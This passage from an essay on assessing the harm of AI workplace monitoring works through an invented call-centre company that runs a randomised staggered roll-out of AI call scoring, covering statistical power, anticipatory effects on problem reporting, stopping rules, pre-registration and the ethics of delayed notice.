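If a harm would cost L and has a probability p, a safeguard that fully prevents it and costs C is worth buying when p × L is greater than C. For example, a company's AI monitor might stop 50 employees from organising a union, a loss they value at $4,000 each, or $200,000 in total. If excluding union discussions from the monitor costs $10,000 and removes the fear, the exclusion is worthwhile whenever the chance of the harm exceeds 5%, although a plaintiff whose evidence showed only a 5% chance of harm would lose in court.

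The monitor saves the company $500,000 a year. On these figures alone, no probability of harm justifies cancelling it, because even a certain loss of $200,000 is smaller than that saving. Someone who takes the rights-based view would reject the comparison, but would still need some reason to think the monitor threatens the freedom to organise, because otherwise anyone could block any system by saying it makes people nervous.

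Weak evidence is enough for small, reversible steps such as delaying a launch, publishing an accurate description or leaving certain channels unmonitored. For a ban or a permanent system, the assessor should first run a proper study if there is time.

Lawsuits and assessments also differ in who has to find the evidence. The unions had to argue about whom the government watches, although only the government knows. An assessment can require the evidence from the organisation that runs the system, which controls the records and decides when to announce it. An employer can collect a baseline by counting forum posts for three months before announcing a monitor, but its employees usually learn that they needed one when it is too late to collect it.

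## A worked assessment of an AI monitoring system

This section uses an invented company to show how an employer could measure the harm in time. The company has 40 offices, each with about 100 staff who answer customers' calls. It already records the calls, and managers listen to a few. It plans to have an AI score every call for accuracy and tone, and to show managers the scores.

Staff can also file problem reports about anything from a billing error to a misleading script. The company fears they will file fewer once they expect an AI to score their calls. A report often leads a manager to a particular call, and an employee may not want to draw attention to a call that an AI has marked down.

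This company's figures are invented, but the technology is in use. Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British company, uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres. Of those in telecoms and finance, 81.3% were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that analyses sentiment. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40%.

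### Before the announcement

The company counts problem reports in every office for six months before it tells anyone about the monitoring system. The average is 9 per 100 staff per month, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between offices. It also surveys staff anonymously about what they expect to change at work. Asking only about AI scoring would start a rumour, so the survey lists AI scoring among several possible changes, such as new shift patterns and new headsets. About 10% of staff expect AI scoring.

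The company then randomly chooses 20 offices to inform first.

| Months | 20 informed offices | 20 uninformed offices |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −1 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0 to 5 | Staff know that scoring will start between months 6 and 9 | No announcement |
| 6 to 8 | Scoring runs in 10 offices, chosen at random | No announcement |
| 9 to 11 | Scoring runs in all 20, if the results allow it | No announcement |
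| 12 onwards | Scoring continues | Staff learn of the plan, with at least six months' notice |

Medical researchers call a randomised staggered roll-out a stepped wedge trial. According to *On Anticipation Effect in Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they usually try to prevent anticipation, for example by revealing each group's start date only shortly beforehand. The company instead gives staff six months' notice, because it wants to measure how they react to it.

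Employers sometimes run experiments like this on their own staff. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a consulting firm that randomly varied whether it listened to its about 2,000 client-facing consultants through surveys, a conversational AI or no structured channel.

### What 40 offices can detect

The company has 4,000 staff, but it randomises offices, and people in the same office tend to behave alike. It therefore treats each office's average as one observation. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

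1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.47

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, explains how to find the smallest effect a study is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. In this study, that is a change of 1.3 reports per 100 staff per month, or about 15% of the baseline. If reports fell by 10%, the study would miss the change more than half the time.

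Forty offices is a fairly large number for this kind of trial. *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of 300 trials that randomised whole groups, with a median of 21 groups per trial.

The company could get a more precise estimate from the same offices by adjusting for their baseline reporting. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that when rollout timing is random, earlier outcomes should get more weight the better they predict later ones. If the correlation between an office's earlier and later reporting is 0.7, this adjustment cuts the standard error from 0.47 to 0.34. Difference-in-differences, which always subtracts the whole baseline gap, would give 0.37 at that correlation and 0.52 at a correlation of 0.4, which is worse than ignoring the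 baseline. The company uses the simple unadjusted comparison for its headline figures because staff can check it by hand.

### Six months of expecting to be scored

From month 0 to month 5, the informed offices file 1.8 fewer reports per 100 staff per month than the uninformed offices, a fall of a fifth. The 95% confidence interval is −1.8 ± 1.96 × 0.47, or about −2.7 to −0.9. No AI has scored a call yet, so this can't be a direct effect of scoring.

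Because there are only 40 offices, the company also checks the result without assuming a bell curve. It shuffles the labels "informed" and "uninformed" among the offices thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If the announcement had no effect on any office, the real difference should be similar to the shuffled ones. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, 1.8.

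In the informed offices, 70% of staff now believe that an AI will score their calls, compared with 10% elsewhere, so the announcement changed the beliefs of about 60% of staff. Dividing the announcement's estimated effect, −1.8, by 0.6 gives −3.0. If the exclusion restriction holds, an office where everybody came to expect scoring would file 3 fewer reports per 100 staff per month than one where nobody did. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.6 gives a range of roughly −4.5 to −1.5.

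The −3.0 can help predict what would happen if the remaining 30% came to believe the announcement. The −1.8 is the announcement's effect so far, and it doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction.

### When scoring starts

In month 6, scoring starts in ten of the informed offices. Over the next three months, these offices file 0.4 fewer reports per 100 staff per month than the ten informed offices still waiting. With only ten offices in each group, the standard error rises to 1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.67, and the interval runs from about −1.7 to 0.9.

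The direct effect therefore remains unknown. Scoring might have prevented nearly as many further reports as the announcement did, or reassured people and restored half of the lost reports. The company would need about 220 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. As in the forum example, even a precise estimate of −0.4 could partly reflect new fear.

The company knows much more about the combined effect. The ten waiting offices are still filing 1.8 fewer reports than the uninformed ones, so the ten with scoring are filing 2.2 fewer (interval about −3.3 to −1.1).

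Wang and colleagues recommend estimating both effects in one model, which for this company would be

reports = office's usual level + month effect + γA + δZ + error

A is 1 in an office that expects scoring but doesn't have it yet, and Z is 1 once scoring has started. The estimated coefficients are γ = −1.8 on A and δ = −2.2 on Z. Leaving out γ biases the estimate of δ, so an analyst who counted the ten waiting offices as unaffected would report that scoring reduces reports by only 0.4.

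### Other explanations for the fall

Staff who expect scoring may take more care, which would leave fewer problems to report. To check this, the company needs a count of problems that doesn't depend on what staff choose to report. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment with such a count. A telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres paid staff partly by the number of donations people pledged, so staff had a reason to invent pledges. The company phoned some of the donors back to check. At four centres it checked 25% of pledges but told staff about only some of the failures, or none, so that checking seemed rarer than it was. When staff heard of no failures at all, the company's checks showed that the ratio of suspicious pledges to verified ones rose by 0.03, from an average of about 0.02.

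The invented company can have reviewers who don't know which offices are informed listen to a random sample of recorded calls. Suppose they estimate that 20 problems worth reporting arise per 100 staff per month in both groups. Uninformed staff then report 9 of the 20 (45%) and informed staff report 7.2 (36%), so informed staff are keeping quiet about problems they would otherwise report. If the reviewers found only 16 problems per 100 staff in the informed offices, 7.2 reports would again be 45%, and reports would have fallen because there were fewer problems.

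Reports could also fall because frequent reporters leave, even if nobody who stays reports less. Suppose ten people in every hundred file half of the reports, or 0.45 a month each, while the others file 0.05 each. If four of the ten quit over the announcement and their replacements file 0.05 each, the office loses 1.6 reports a month per hundred staff, nearly all of the 1.8 fall. The company should compare how many people leave each group. In this example, one extra departure per hundred staff could explain at most 0.4 of the fall. The announcement would still have caused these losses, but promising staff that they can report safely won't bring back people who have left.

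Rumours reaching the uninformed offices would make the effect look smaller. If belief there had risen to 40%, the gap in belief would be 30 points and the expected gap in reports only 0.9. Halving the gap in belief quadruples the number of offices a study needs, by J-PAL's formula. Staff also quickly share what they have heard. Nagin and colleagues calculate that three fundraisers who each heard of no failed checks in one week would have good reason to suspect that checking had dropped. The company should therefore repeat its survey of beliefs every month.

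Annoyance at the announcement itself would violate the exclusion restriction. If it accounted for 0.6 of the lost reports, belief would account for 1.2, and the effect per believer would be −2.0 instead of −3.0. Attitudes to an employer can matter this much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that in the fundraising experiment, staff with a below-median opinion of the company logged 79% more bad calls. One check is to look at reports unrelated to calls, such as those about broken heating. Annoyance might lead staff to stop making these reports too, but fear of call scoring would give them no reason to.

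Finally, the effect may fade. A gap that fell from 2.4 in the first two months to 1.8 in the next two and 1.2 in the last two would also average 1.8 while heading towards zero. At the start of the fundraising experiment, each suspicious pledge that went unreported to staff was followed by about 1.3 more the next week, but the figure for the whole experiment was only about 0.5. The invented company's gap was still 1.8 in months 6 to 8, so it shows no sign of fading yet. After month 12, the company will have no uninformed offices left for comparison.

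### What went unreported

The company now knows that about 1.8 reports per 100 staff are missing each month, but not what they would have been about. Losing complaints about the canteen matters less than losing warnings about customers in danger. Sorting the reports by subject helps, but some losses never appear in a reporting system.

The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) describes a nurse at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, who took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to spend time comforting her but held back, afraid that a longer call would hurt her own monthly score. Kaiser says it does not use average call length to assess performance. A count of problem reports would not include this call, because the nurse had no problem to report except the scoring itself.

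An outside researcher should therefore interview current and former staff from both groups of offices. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026), a study of call centres in Britain and Greece, was based on 34 interviews, which would be a manageable number here too. The interviewer should ask about specific episodes but shouldn't play people recordings of problems they failed to report, because that would turn the study into another form of monitoring. If staff won't speak openly, a list experiment could give a rough estimate of how many have withheld a report.

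Suppose staff in the informed offices say they still report faulty software but have stopped reporting their own mistakes, because a report would draw managers' attention to the call. The company could then promise not to score any call that an employee mentions in a problem report, and test whether reporting recovers.

### Which result should stop the system

The company should agree the stopping rule with staff representatives before month 0, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Suppose they decide, after looking at what past reports prevented, that losing more than one report per 100 staff per month would be unacceptable. That limit is a judgement about harm and can't come from a statistical formula. After three months, they apply it to the offices with scoring.

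| Result compared with the uninformed offices | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval rules out a loss of more than 1 | Extend scoring |
| The best estimate is a loss of more than 1, and the interval excludes zero | Cancel scoring as planned |
| Anything else | Change the system and test it again |

The estimated loss is 2.2, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.3, so the company should cancel the system. The company doesn't need to know how much of the loss is anticipatory, because it can't run the system without people expecting to be monitored.

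A more cautious company would have stopped in month 6, when the announcement alone had already reduced the number of reports by 1.8. The argument for going ahead in ten offices is that staff may have feared something worse than the real system and might have started reporting again once they had experienced it. That justifies a short trial, but the company should end it immediately if the reviewers find that staff have stopped reporting customers in danger.

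The rule often fails to clear harmless systems. With ten scored and 20 uninformed offices, the standard error is 0.58, so the interval rules out a loss of more than 1 only if the estimate is above +0.14. For a system with no effect, that would happen about 40% of the time, and otherwise the company would usually have to test again. Adjusting for the baseline, with the same correlation of 0.7, would raise the chance to about 67%, so there is good reason to use the adjusted estimate for this decision.

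The company would also have to measure any gain in performance before claiming that it makes up for the lost reports, since the meta-analyses of monitoring found no gain on average. Scientific American reports that a 2025 review by König reached a similar conclusion.

### What to publish, and when

The company should write down its main outcome, calculations and stopping rule before month 0. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) gives guidance on what a randomised trial's protocol should contain. Publishing the plan immediately would inform the uninformed offices, so the company should lodge a dated copy with an outside body or a registry that can keep it private until month 12.

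It should then publish the plan and the results together, whatever they are. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, provide a 30-item checklist for reporting randomised trials, with a new section on open science. For this company, the most important items are:

- the exact wording of the announcement, and who knew about the plan at each stage
- monthly reports, beliefs and departures for each office, including the baseline
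- every outcome it planned to measure, with intervals
- any change to the plan, and the reason for it
- the stopping rule and the decision it led to.

The company should also release its code and data, with any details that could identify an employee removed, so that others can check its analysis. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed an influential study of police training in Chicago that had reported large falls in complaints and use of force. They found a statistical error that had inflated the estimates, and worked with the original researchers to correct it. The corrected analysis showed no significant effect on complaints.

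### When the company can't randomise

If practical constraints decide which office gets a system first, the comparison can still be fair as long as the order is unrelated to problem reports. Suppose each office switches to AI scoring when its telephone contract runs out. The company could compare offices whose contracts ended early with those whose contracts ended later, counting from the date staff first heard about the change. If managers instead chose the offices with the most complaints, the company would have to use difference-in-differences and show how far the trends could differ before its conclusion changed.

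If the system is already public, the company can no longer measure a baseline unaffected by people's expectations. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) treats an affected baseline as a mixture of people who have already reacted and people who haven't, which lets the company estimate a range for the total loss. Suppose half the staff already expected scoring when counting began, and the company assumes that universal belief would remove between 0 and 4 reports per 100 staff. The baseline was then between 0 and 2 reports per 100 staff too low. If reports fall by another 0.4 per 100 staff when scoring starts, the total loss is between 0.4 and 2.4. This range is only as reliable as the assumed maximum of 4.

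The company can also randomise a safeguard by promising 20 randomly chosen offices of the 40 that it won't score any call mentioned in a problem report, then making the same promise to the others six months later. If reports rise by 1.2 in the first 20, fear of scoring had been suppressing at least some reports. This test would miss any fear that the promise doesn't relieve, including among staff who don't believe it.

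### Whether it is fair to tell some offices later

The company deliberately keeps a plan from half its staff for a year. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* rejects the common justification for delays in trials, that everyone gets the treatment in the end, and asks why it should be acceptable to delay something that it would be wrong to withhold.

Uninformed staff do lose something, since someone who turns down another job in month 4 might have taken it if she had known about the plan. But the delay also postpones the scoring, so she still gets at least six months' notice, the same minimum as everyone else. Without the experiment, the company would have announced the plan everywhere in month 0 and exposed all 40 offices to the harm. The delay is defensible only if no AI scores the uninformed offices' calls in the meantime, even secretly. Managers there must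 also answer truthfully if asked about the plan, even though this weakens the study. People hired during the delay should be free to leave without penalty when they find out.

Weijer and colleagues wrote their guidance for health research, but much of it applies here. Managers can't consent on behalf of their staff. Researchers need each participant's consent unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee can do so only if the study would be infeasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. The study meets the first condition because asking for informed consent to delayed notice would reveal the plan. The second is debatable when scores can affect pay, and an outside committee should decide, not the company. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) identifies 24 gaps in the guidance and notes that researchers still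 disagree about when a waiver is appropriate.

The company could tell all 4,000 staff that it will introduce some workplace changes at different times in different offices and study the results, without naming the changes. It should show the full plan to staff representatives before making a final decision. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted representatives only after they had decided to adopt AI. Representatives may reasonably refuse to keep the plan secret from the people they represent, and in some places the law may not allow such secrecy.

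In that case, the company should tell everyone in month 0 and randomise only when scoring starts. It would lose its randomised estimate of the anticipatory effect, though it could still compare reports before and after the announcement. With 20 offices in each group, it would have a better chance of detecting a further effect once scoring started.
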